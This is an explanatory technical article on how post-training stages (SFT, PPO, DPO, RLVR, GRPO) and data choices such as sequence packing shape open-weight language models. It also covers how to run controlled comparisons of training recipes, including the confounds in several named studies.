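# How training stages and data design shape the behaviour of open-weight language models

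## From base model to assistant: the training stages

Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an instruct model, an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It runs in stages, and developers choose the order of the stages and the data for each, including which example replies to show the model, how many comparisons between replies to collect, and whether to collect them before or during training.

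Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so outside researchers can study these choices by repeating the training from the same starting point. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) varied the choices one at a time on Gemma-2b, a small Google model, then combined the settings that worked best. It reported higher scores than the official instruct versions of Gemma-2b and Meta's Llama-3-8b, meaning those released by the base models' own developers.

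### What a base model does

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Base training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run, in which the Allen Institute for AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied over 95% of the data in the first and longest phase.

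Suppose a user types "A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs are in 7 boxes?" A base model may continue with "42", a second exercise, or four multiple-choice options, since all of these follow such questions on the web. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies. The paper describes post-training as selecting the wanted behaviour from a much wider range that the base model has already acquired.

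The boundary between the two kinds of training has become less sharp. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, included instructions and written-out reasoning in the later part of base training to prepare the model for the training that followed.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example replies to prompts. The examples first need a common format, called a chat template, which wraps every message in marker tokens that show where it begins and ends and who sent it. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives the full template for Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model family. The template has separate markers for the system message (standing instructions), the developer message (which lists available tools), the user's message and the assistant's reply.

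In such a format, one marker opens the user's turn, the egg question follows, a second marker closes the turn, and a third opens the assistant's turn. The model still only predicts the next token, but in every fine-tuning example it has seen, a reply follows the third marker. The exact template makes a modest difference. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared five templates on an intermediate data mixture and obtained average benchmark scores between 51.6 and 53.0.

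For a prompt $x$ and an example reply $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the SFT loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the reply tokens:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $y_{<t}$ is the reply tokens before position $t$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. For example, if the reply is "42 eggs.", counted as three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is their sum, 1.02. Training lowers the loss by raising those probabilities.

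The sum leaves out the user's question, so the model reads the question but does not learn to write it. This is called loss masking. Yu and colleagues divided the sum by the number of reply tokens, which gives 0.34 in the example. Lambert and colleagues preferred the plain sum. Dividing changes how much a long reply counts relative to a short one. The way developers batch examples also changes this, including sequence packing, which joins several examples into one long sequence.

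### Reward models and reinforcement learning

SFT only raises the probability of the replies in its dataset and cannot mark one reply as worse than another. Comparisons supply that information, and Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two replies than to write an expert one. A preference pair is two replies to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the egg question, the chosen reply might be "Each box holds 6 eggs, so 7 boxes hold 42" and the rejected one "Around 40 eggs". The judge that marks them can be a person or another language model.

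The older way of using such pairs first trains a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score $r(x,y)$. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that one reply beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty on the distance from a frozen copy of the SFT model keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from converging on a single high-scoring answer. The method takes a lot of compute because it needs several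 networks and constant sampling. In one comparison by Lambert and colleagues, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while the direct method described next took about 4 hours on one.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective as the older method, which maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over replies that the trained model writes.

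For any reward, the model $\pi^*$ that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best model's probability for each reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing it is impractical because it requires summing over every possible reply.

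Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms are identical and cancel:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right]$$

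The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, inserts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and takes the negative logarithm. If $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ are the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities for the chosen and rejected replies, the DPO loss for one pair is:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_c - \rho_r)\big), \qquad \rho_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

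Small numbers show how it behaves. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen reply a probability of 0.02 and the rejected reply 0.04. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose that after some training the chosen reply has risen to 0.03 and the rejected one has fallen to 0.02. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.5, with logarithms of 0.41 and −0.69, and the gap between them is 1.10. The odds of the chosen reply against the rejected one have gone from 1:2 to 3:2, a threefold shift. The loss after this shift depends on $\beta$:

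| $\beta$ | $\beta$ × gap | Loss after the threefold shift | Shift in odds needed to bring the loss to 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 59,049-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 9-fold |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 3-fold |

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model must move from the reference model to bring the loss down, after which the pressure to move further fades. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the 59,049-fold shift, spread over a hundred tokens of the chosen reply, amounts to a rise of only about 12% per token.

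The gradient of the loss pushes each update to raise the log-probability of the chosen reply and lower that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so the chosen reply need not become more probable. If training halved its probability and cut that of the rejected reply to a sixth, the odds would still shift threefold towards the chosen reply, and the loss would be the same as for any other threefold shift.

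*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO's distance constraint enters the loss through the reference model. The loss has no separate distance penalty. Developers normally use the SFT checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning, as the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, Lambert and colleagues computed its log-probabilities once and stored them, which saved memory.

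Values of $\beta$ from different papers are not always comparable. Yu and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments on dataset size, while Lambert and colleagues settled on 5 for a length-normalised version of DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the reply. For a pair of 50-token replies, a $\beta$ of 5 in that version has the same effect as 0.1 in the original.

The source of the pairs is a separate choice from the loss, and three terms describe it:

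- Offline preference learning uses pairs that developers fixed before training started.
- Online preference learning samples replies from the current model during training and has a judge rank them.
- On-policy data consists of replies written by the model in training, or by a very recent version of it.

Offline training can also use on-policy data. For example, Lambert and colleagues sampled replies from their own SFT model and added them to a dataset that they then left unchanged.

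### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For some prompts, a program can check the answer, so no judge or reward model is needed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks as the reward. In Lambert and colleagues' version, a correct reply earns 10 points and any other reply earns 0, again with a penalty for distance from the starting model. For the egg question, the program would extract the final number and compare it with 42. For an instruction such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs", it would count the paragraphs. Their training set held about 30,000 such prompts. The program checks only the result, so a reply that reached 42 by faulty reasoning would earn full reward.

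Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR with PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the reward a reply is likely to earn. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces that network by sampling a group of replies to the same prompt and scoring each one against the rest. Walsh and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt for their 32-billion-parameter model. If 4 of the 16 were right, training would make those 4 more probable and the other 12 less so. If all 16 were right, or all 16 wrong, their scores would be equal and the group would contribute no gradient. Ettinger and colleagues filter out such groups.

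### How pipelines have changed

Developers have combined these stages in different ways. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the history from InstructGPT onward, the OpenAI model that established the reward-model approach.

| Pipeline | Date | Stages in order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT → reward model → PPO | Lambert and Timbers |
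| Zephyr | 2023 | SFT → DPO | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Reward model → rejection sampling → SFT → DPO, over six rounds | Lambert and Timbers |
| LIONs | 2024 | SFT → offline DPO → online DPO | Yu and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Lambert and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 (Think and Instruct) | December 2025 | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 | 2026 | SFT → long-context SFT → RLVR → DPO → SDPO (8B model only) | Xu and colleagues |

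Rejection sampling, in the Llama 3 row, means generating several replies to a prompt and keeping those that the reward model scores highest. Apertus 1.5 puts DPO after RLVR, the reverse of the order in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. In the last stage of Apertus 1.5, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a judge first writes feedback on a reply based on a published charter of values. The developers then compute the probabilities that the model assigns to the same reply with the feedback in its context, and train the model to match those probabilities without the feedback.

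Other pipelines differ more from this sequence. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, improved mainly through large-scale RLVR. In 2026 several developers adopted what Lambert and Timbers call multi-teacher on-policy distillation. These developers train specialist models, for instance in mathematics and code, and then train one general model on its own replies to match the relevant specialist token by token. Lambert and Timbers attribute the change partly to conflicts between skills, since a single reinforcement learning run that mixes many domains eventually improves one at the expense of another.

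### Open weights and open recipes

An open-weight release may include only the model's parameters. Walsh and colleagues describe such models as only the final product of a long development process, which makes them insufficient for many kinds of research. A fully open release includes the weights, training data, code and recipe. Ettinger and colleagues also publish the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, so that others can examine the model before and after each stage. Xu and colleagues also call for open values, meaning that the principles guiding a model's behaviour should be public documents.

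Tülu 3 falls between the two categories. Lambert and colleagues released all of their post-training data and code but started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which are open-weight only. Other researchers can therefore repeat the post-training but cannot inspect what the base models had already learned.

### How researchers score the results

Some tests have answers that a program can mark. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, averages a model's scores on reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tasks. Papers also often report individual tests: MMLU for knowledge across 57 subjects, GSM8K for school-level word problems, MATH for harder mathematics, and IFEval for following instructions that a program can check. Lambert and colleagues take an unweighted average of twelve benchmarks, including tests of coding and safety. They also kept a second set of tests,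 whose scores they did not look at during development, to check how far their choices suited only the first set.

The other group of tests uses a judge model to measure the quality of open-ended chat. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult user requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of different models. The judge compares each of the tested model's replies with one from GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate, corrected for length because both people and model judges tend to favour longer replies. In MT-Bench, the judge grades two-turn conversations from one to ten.

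Scores from these chat tests depend on the judge and on the reference replies. For most of their experiments, Yu and colleagues used reference replies from GPT-3.5-turbo, because they considered GPT-4 too strong a comparison for a 2-billion-parameter model. They used GPT-4o as the judge because they considered GPT-4-turbo too expensive. They marked the modified test with an asterisk because its win rates are not comparable with those of the standard version.

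## What makes a comparison of training recipes controlled

A controlled comparison changes one factor between training runs and keeps the others the same, such as the base model, data, tuning effort and evaluation. If the scores differ by more than repeated runs of a single recipe do, that factor is the likely cause. A leaderboard helps people choose a model, but it cannot show which training choice made that model better, because finished models usually differ in many ways at once.

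*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for models built on the same base model, Llama 2 13B. Meta's official Llama 2 Chat averaged 57.7 on the paper's benchmarks, and the paper's PPO model averaged 62.2. These two models differ in SFT examples, preference data and training settings, so the 4.5-point gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The paper's DPO model averaged 61.0. It started from the same SFT checkpoint as the PPO model and learned from the same preference pairs, so the 1.2-point gap between them is better evidence about the effect of the algorithm.

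### Common confounds

A confound is a second difference between two runs that could also explain the result. The usual ones in post-training research are the starting checkpoint, the number of updates, the tuning, the answer format, the judge and the random seed.

The starting checkpoint matters because researchers measure a recipe's gain against that checkpoint's score. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning, but did not find the improvements. The original papers had reported much lower scores for the starting models than earlier evaluations had.

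The number of updates often changes with the size of the dataset. If two runs each make three passes over their datasets, the run on 100,000 pairs makes ten times as many updates as the run on 10,000. A higher score could come from the extra pairs or from the longer training.

A method can also score higher because its developers tuned it more carefully than its rivals. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight preference losses with the same hyperparameter search, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and after tuning every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Giving every method the same learning rate does not make a comparison fair, since methods work best at different rates. Yu and colleagues, for example,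 used a rate 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO.

When a program marks a test, the format of the answers affects the score. A program that accepts only answers given after a set phrase will mark "That makes 42 eggs" wrong, even if 42 is correct. Training that teaches the model to use the phrase will then raise its score, even if its arithmetic has not improved.

Judges can share the preferences that shaped the training data. Ivison and colleagues used reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. When they weakened the distance penalty, scores rose on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, but fell on GSM8K. Judges also make mistakes. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, put their judge's accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes favour neither side, a model that gives the better answer in 60% of comparisons will appear to win only 54%. With the 200 prompts they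 used, the standard error of a win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so they could easily miss that model's advantage.

The random seed sets the order of the training examples and any random starting values. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Reported error bars usually include only sampling error, the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, the standard error from sampling is about 1.4 points for a model that gets half of them right. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with new seeds to measure its "noise floor" and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice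 the sampling variance.

### The design of LIONs

Yu and colleagues addressed several of these confounds by using one base model, Gemma-2b, and drawing the data for each stage from a fixed public collection.

| Stage | Data | What they varied |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.84 million examples (878 million tokens) from seven datasets | Packing or padding, loss masking, number of examples |
| Offline DPO | Pool of 264,000 preference pairs from six datasets | Sequence length, reference model, $\beta$, number of pairs, training steps, filtering method |
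| Online DPO | About 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset | Number of online pairs |

In the SFT experiments, all models made three passes over their data with the same batch size and learning rate. Padding, the alternative to packing, fills short sequences with blank tokens and cuts off long ones. Packed and padded versions of a dataset contain different numbers of sequences, so these runs may not have made the same number of updates.

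For the offline stage, Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-2b on up to 10,000 pairs from each of twelve candidate datasets, scored each model on MT-Bench and kept the best six datasets. Human raters had marked about two thirds of the pairs in the resulting pool, and GPT-4 models had marked the rest. To study dataset size, they drew random samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs from this pool, so the samples differed in size but not in origin. They also varied the number of training steps separately for each sample, which let them distinguish the effect of more data from that of longer training.

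Every online run started from the same checkpoint, which had already been trained on 10,000 offline pairs. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and Pair-RM, a small ranking model, selected the best and worst as the preference pair. Models from all three stages were evaluated on the same two benchmarks, the Open LLM Leaderboard and the modified Arena-Hard.

The design has two main limits. Yu and colleagues report a single score for most settings, with no measure of variation between seeds. They also acknowledge that they studied each stage independently, so the best value of $\beta$ after one kind of SFT might not be the best after another. They chose the sequential approach because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Testing every combination of four SFT strategies, five values of $\beta$ and three dataset sizes would take 60 runs, while testing each set of options separately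 takes 12.

### Ranking data, algorithm and reward model

Ivison and colleagues asked which parts of preference training matter most. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that averaged 56.8 on their eleven benchmarks, and varied four factors in turn.

| Factor | Options | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 14 datasets, all with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO or PPO, on five datasets | PPO higher by 0.7 on average |
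| Reward model | Four models, all with PPO | 61.6 to 62.8 |
| Prompts used in PPO | UltraFeedback alone, or with added mathematics and code | Added prompts lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.7 |

Ivison and colleagues ranked the factors in that order of importance, with preference data first. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback in which GPT-4 had rated several aspects of each reply separately. The quality of these ratings mattered more than the quality of the replies. When they used replies from only strong, only middling or only weak models, the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively.

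Such a ranking depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The two lowest-scoring preference datasets consisted of votes from Chatbot Arena, and training on one of them reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without these two datasets, the range of scores for preference data shrinks from 9.5 points to 4.8, and data still ranks first but by a smaller margin.

Better reward models brought little overall benefit. Training the 13B reward model on more data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the language model trained with it averaged 0.6 points lower than before. A 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback helped mainly with school mathematics, raising GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%.

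PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the average difference was statistically significant. PPO did better in reasoning, coding and safety but worse in truthfulness. Both algorithms used the same labelled pairs, but DPO made three passes over them, while PPO made one pass over the prompts and generated new replies during training. Training on UltraFeedback took three days with PPO and nine hours with DPO. The comparison therefore controls for labelled data but not for compute or the use of on-policy replies.

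A larger study reached a different result for PPO. Spangher and colleagues compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. They used 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on summarisation and on a dataset of helpful and harmless replies. DPO, GRPO and the simpler reinforcement learning method REINFORCE were in the leading group, but PPO was not.

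This study's version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so it did not directly replicate the work of Ivison and colleagues, who compared offline DPO with online PPO. PPO's advantage in their comparison may have come from fresh replies rather than the algorithm. The smaller models and narrower tasks could also explain the different outcome.

### OXRL: eight algorithms at four sizes

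In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tried to remove differences in software as well. Li's framework, OXRL, runs 51 algorithms with the same code for loading models, feeding in data and evaluating results. Li made about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5, a model family from Alibaba, and compared eight algorithms on models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (B), though not every algorithm ran at every size. Li trained the models on problems from GSM8K and mainly measured their accuracy on other GSM8K problems.

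Three of the methods are related to DPO. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed gap between the replies. KTO learns from single replies marked good or bad. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the replies' average log-probability per token. The three online methods, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are versions of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
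| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9% | 39.6% | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2% | 5.2% | – | – |

SGRPO scored highest at 1.5B, but it used about 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.23 for SFT. CISPO failed at both sizes where Li tried it. The 1.5B scores for CISPO and GSPO come from checkpoints saved after the first of three passes over the data. SimPO was the weakest offline method at the three smaller sizes and the strongest at 7B.

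The five methods differed far less on tests other than GSM8K. At 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst was 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 points on MATH, and 0.47 points on an average of three general reasoning tests, where no method changed the starting model's score by more than 0.3 points. Li notes that the order of the methods changed on MATH. But with 5,000 questions and scores near 27%, the standard error of each MATH score is about 0.6 points, so that order is weak evidence of which method is better.

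Li concludes that model size matters most, with an effect of about 50 points on GSM8K, followed by the type of training at about 10, the choice between online and offline methods at about 9, and the exact loss function at about 1. The 9-point figure comes from comparing SGRPO with DPO, but these methods also differ in their losses, and only DPO had a constraint on distance from the starting model.

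### What the starting models and settings explain

Li started every run from a Qwen 2.5 Instruct model, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Li chose these models because most practitioners start from such models. The results therefore cover further training of an assistant on school mathematics, and may not apply to turning a base model into an assistant, which Yu and colleagues studied.

SFT and the preference methods also trained on different data. SFT used the reference solutions supplied with GSM8K, while the preference methods used pairs built from the model's own answers. Every method used the same learning rate, a twentieth of the rate Yu and colleagues used for SFT. That rate may have been too low for SFT, which could partly explain why it gained only 0.6 points at 7B.

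The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. To check whether LoRA caused the change in ranking, Li repeated three of the methods with it at 3B. SFT and SimPO scored almost the same as with full training, and DPO's score changed by less than it varied between seeds. Li did not have the hardware for full training at 7B, so LoRA could still have an effect that appears only in the larger model.

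### How answer format changed the ranking

Li scored GSM8K in two ways. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring can extract a number from replies that don't follow it. The main results use strict scoring, and the choice of method makes a large difference to the scores.

| Size and method | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B starting model | 10.69% | 62.93% |
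| 3B SFT | 18.04% | 44.28% |
| 3B DPO | 16.45% | 42.91% |
| 3B SimPO | 6.90% | 40.56% |
| 7B SFT | 76.42% | 80.29% |
| 7B DPO | 83.85% | 84.99% |
| 7B IPO | 81.35% | 83.09% |
| 7B KTO | 80.21% | 82.49% |
| 7B SimPO | 85.82% | 80.97% |

At 3B, SFT and DPO appear to improve the model under strict scoring, but under flexible scoring all three methods leave it at least 18 points worse than before training. The format problem also explains why the 3B starting model has a lower strict score than the 1.5B one. Much of the apparent jump in ability from 3B to 7B is therefore a change in how reliably the models format their answers.

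At 7B, SimPO ranks first of five under strict scoring but fourth under flexible scoring. The flexible ranking is not fully reliable either. SimPO's strict score is higher than its flexible score, so the flexible method must have missed some correct answers that the strict one accepted. Li attributes part of the reversal between small and large models to format, and suggests that SimPO learns formatting well because it has no reference model. The evidence supports the claim that SimPO's 7B model was the best at giving correct answers in the required form, but not that the methods' ranking in mathematical ability reversed between small and large models.

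### A bug that hid the variation between seeds

After the first experiments, Li found that changing the seed had not changed the order of the training data. OXRL shuffles its data with DistributedSampler, a component of the PyTorch library, which uses seed 0 unless it is given another value. OXRL had not given it one. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% under three supposedly different seeds.

Li fixed the problem and reran the offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO now scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, below its original figure. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The order of the five methods stayed the same.

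The evidence at other sizes is weaker. At 3B, DPO scored 16.5% with one seed and 12.4% with another. KTO's only corrected run scored 15.3%, between those two results, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after the fix, so SimPO's first place there is based on only one ordering of the data.

*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, contains the same kind of error. Its seed changed the initial parameters but not the order of the data, so the paper treats its reported variation as a lower limit.

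### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, and the highest-scoring variant, ORPO, which adds an SFT term to the preference loss, averaged 53.9%. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 1.3% of the time.

That would normally count as significant, but with 19 comparisons, about one is likely to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.26%. ORPO did not pass the corrected threshold, and SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from plain DPO, scoring 11.5 points worse.

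This does not show that the other variants are equal to DPO. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), a study of language models applied to graph data, warns against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If a variant's scores varied as much, it would have to lead by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. The experiment could easily miss a real gain of 2 or 3 points, and it cannot support an estimate as precise as Li's figure of 1 point for the effect of the loss function.

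*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) is more cautious about a similar result. It compared nine recipes for training a model to rely on information in its prompt, all starting from the same checkpoint. Two versions of GRPO produced small gains, but these shrank when the researchers repeated the training with four seeds, and the confidence intervals included zero. The paper claims only an upper limit on the effect, not that there is no effect.

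The sampler bug also casts doubt on the measured variation between seeds. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses under all five seeds, which suggests that the runs were identical. Li's evaluation always picks the most probable next token, so identical models should receive identical scores. Yet Li also reports that accuracy varied between seeds for every method, which is hard to reconcile with the identical losses.

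Gorbatovski and colleagues give stronger support for using plain DPO, because they tuned each loss separately and tested several model families. The one consistent difference they found was that losses that compare the two replies in a pair, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, did better than losses that score each reply on its own. This difference appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

SimPO was in the stronger group in the tuned comparison but came last among Li's variants, which ran on default settings. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but SimPO divides the log-probability of a reply by its length, so on a 100-token reply its $\beta$ is equivalent to only 0.001 in DPO. SimPO's poor result at 1.5B may therefore reflect an unsuitable setting more than a weakness of the method.

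## Sequence packing and the weight of each example

Training examples differ in length, but a GPU works most easily on rows of tokens that are all the same length. Padding and packing both produce such rows, and developers usually choose packing to save time. But packing changes how many updates the model receives, which text training discards, and how much each example counts in the loss, so it can also change the finished model.

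### Padding, random packing and greedy packing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Packing Analysis*, compare three methods:

- Padding gives every conversation its own row, fills up short rows with blank tokens and cuts off any text beyond the maximum length.
- Random packing joins all the conversations into one long stream and cuts the stream into rows of the maximum length. A cut can fall inside a conversation, which leaves a question at the end of one row and its answer at the start of the next.
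- Greedy packing sorts the conversations from longest to shortest and adds each one to the current row if it fits whole. If it does not fit, it starts a new row. Conversations longer than a full row still lose their ends.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* gives an example with rows of 8 tokens and five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Applying each method to it gives these results:

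| Method | Rows | Tokens kept (of 31) | Blank tokens | Documents cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 5 | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| Random packing, in the order given | 4 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Greedy packing | 4 | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Best-fit packing | 4 | 31 | 1 | 1 |

Random packing cuts the stream after tokens 8, 16 and 24, and each cut falls inside a document. Best-fit packing, which *Fewer Truncations* proposes, divides the 14-token document into pieces of 8 and 6 tokens and then tries to fit all the documents into as few rows as possible. It keeps all the text and cuts only the document that is too long for one row.

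The savings grow with the maximum length, because longer rows leave more space to fill. *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (2025) reports that packing made training on the Tülu 3 data 2.6 times faster with rows of 4,000 tokens and 7.3 times faster with rows of 128,000.

### Cross-contamination

To predict a token, a language model uses attention to weigh and combine information from every earlier token in the row. If a row contains a list of French phrases followed by the egg question, the model uses the phrases as context for the arithmetic. Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021) call this cross-contamination in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*. A separator token marks the boundary between two examples, but attention can still cross it.

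Krell and colleagues prevented this in BERT, an earlier Google language model, with two changes. An attention mask sets the attention weight between tokens from different examples to zero. Position numbers restart with each example, so a two-token example followed by a three-token one has positions 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. With both changes, the model makes the same predictions for an example whether or not it shares a row. The changes slowed processing by 4 to 5%, but packing made training about 1.9 times faster overall.

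*NSP* (2026) treats the mask and adjusted positions as part of the standard packing method. Some projects still leave the mask out, including *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

For ordinary fine-tuning data, the mask seems to matter little. *Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested random packing with and without the mask on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, with five runs per setting. Across the nine comparisons, the mask raised the average score by 0.4 points on average and 1.1 at most, and never lowered it.

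### Packing Analysis: higher scores with fewer updates

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the LLaMA-3 8B and 70B base models on four datasets, with rows of up to 4,096 tokens. They separated packed conversations with an end marker and do not describe an attention mask. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks.

| Dataset | Conversations | Model | Padding | Random packing | Greedy packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
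| WildChat (GPT-4) | 69,000 | 8B | 49.58 | 49.46 | 50.60 |
| | | 70B | 61.50 | 65.97 | 65.92 |
| TULU | 326,000 | 8B | 46.72 | 47.66 | 48.31 |
| | | 70B | 61.96 | 61.77 | 64.02 |
| WildChat (full) | 652,000 | 8B | 48.99 | 49.03 | 50.87 |
| | | 70B | 62.62 | 63.43 | 63.53 |
| Open-source 1M | 1.2 million | 8B | 54.30 | 54.95 | 55.05 |
| | | 70B | 66.12 | 67.26 | 67.54 |

Greedy packing beat padding in all eight cases, and random packing beat it in six. The counts were the same on WildBench, a chat test of 1,024 tasks judged by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues conclude that packing helps larger models more. The benchmark averages support this on three of the four datasets, but on the full WildChat data, greedy packing gained 1.9 points for the 8B model and 0.9 for the 70B model.

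Some of these gains depend heavily on one test. For example, the 8B model's 1.9-point gain comes mostly from HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, where it solved 13 more problems, raising its score by 8 points. Wang and colleagues report one score per setting and no measure of variation between seeds.

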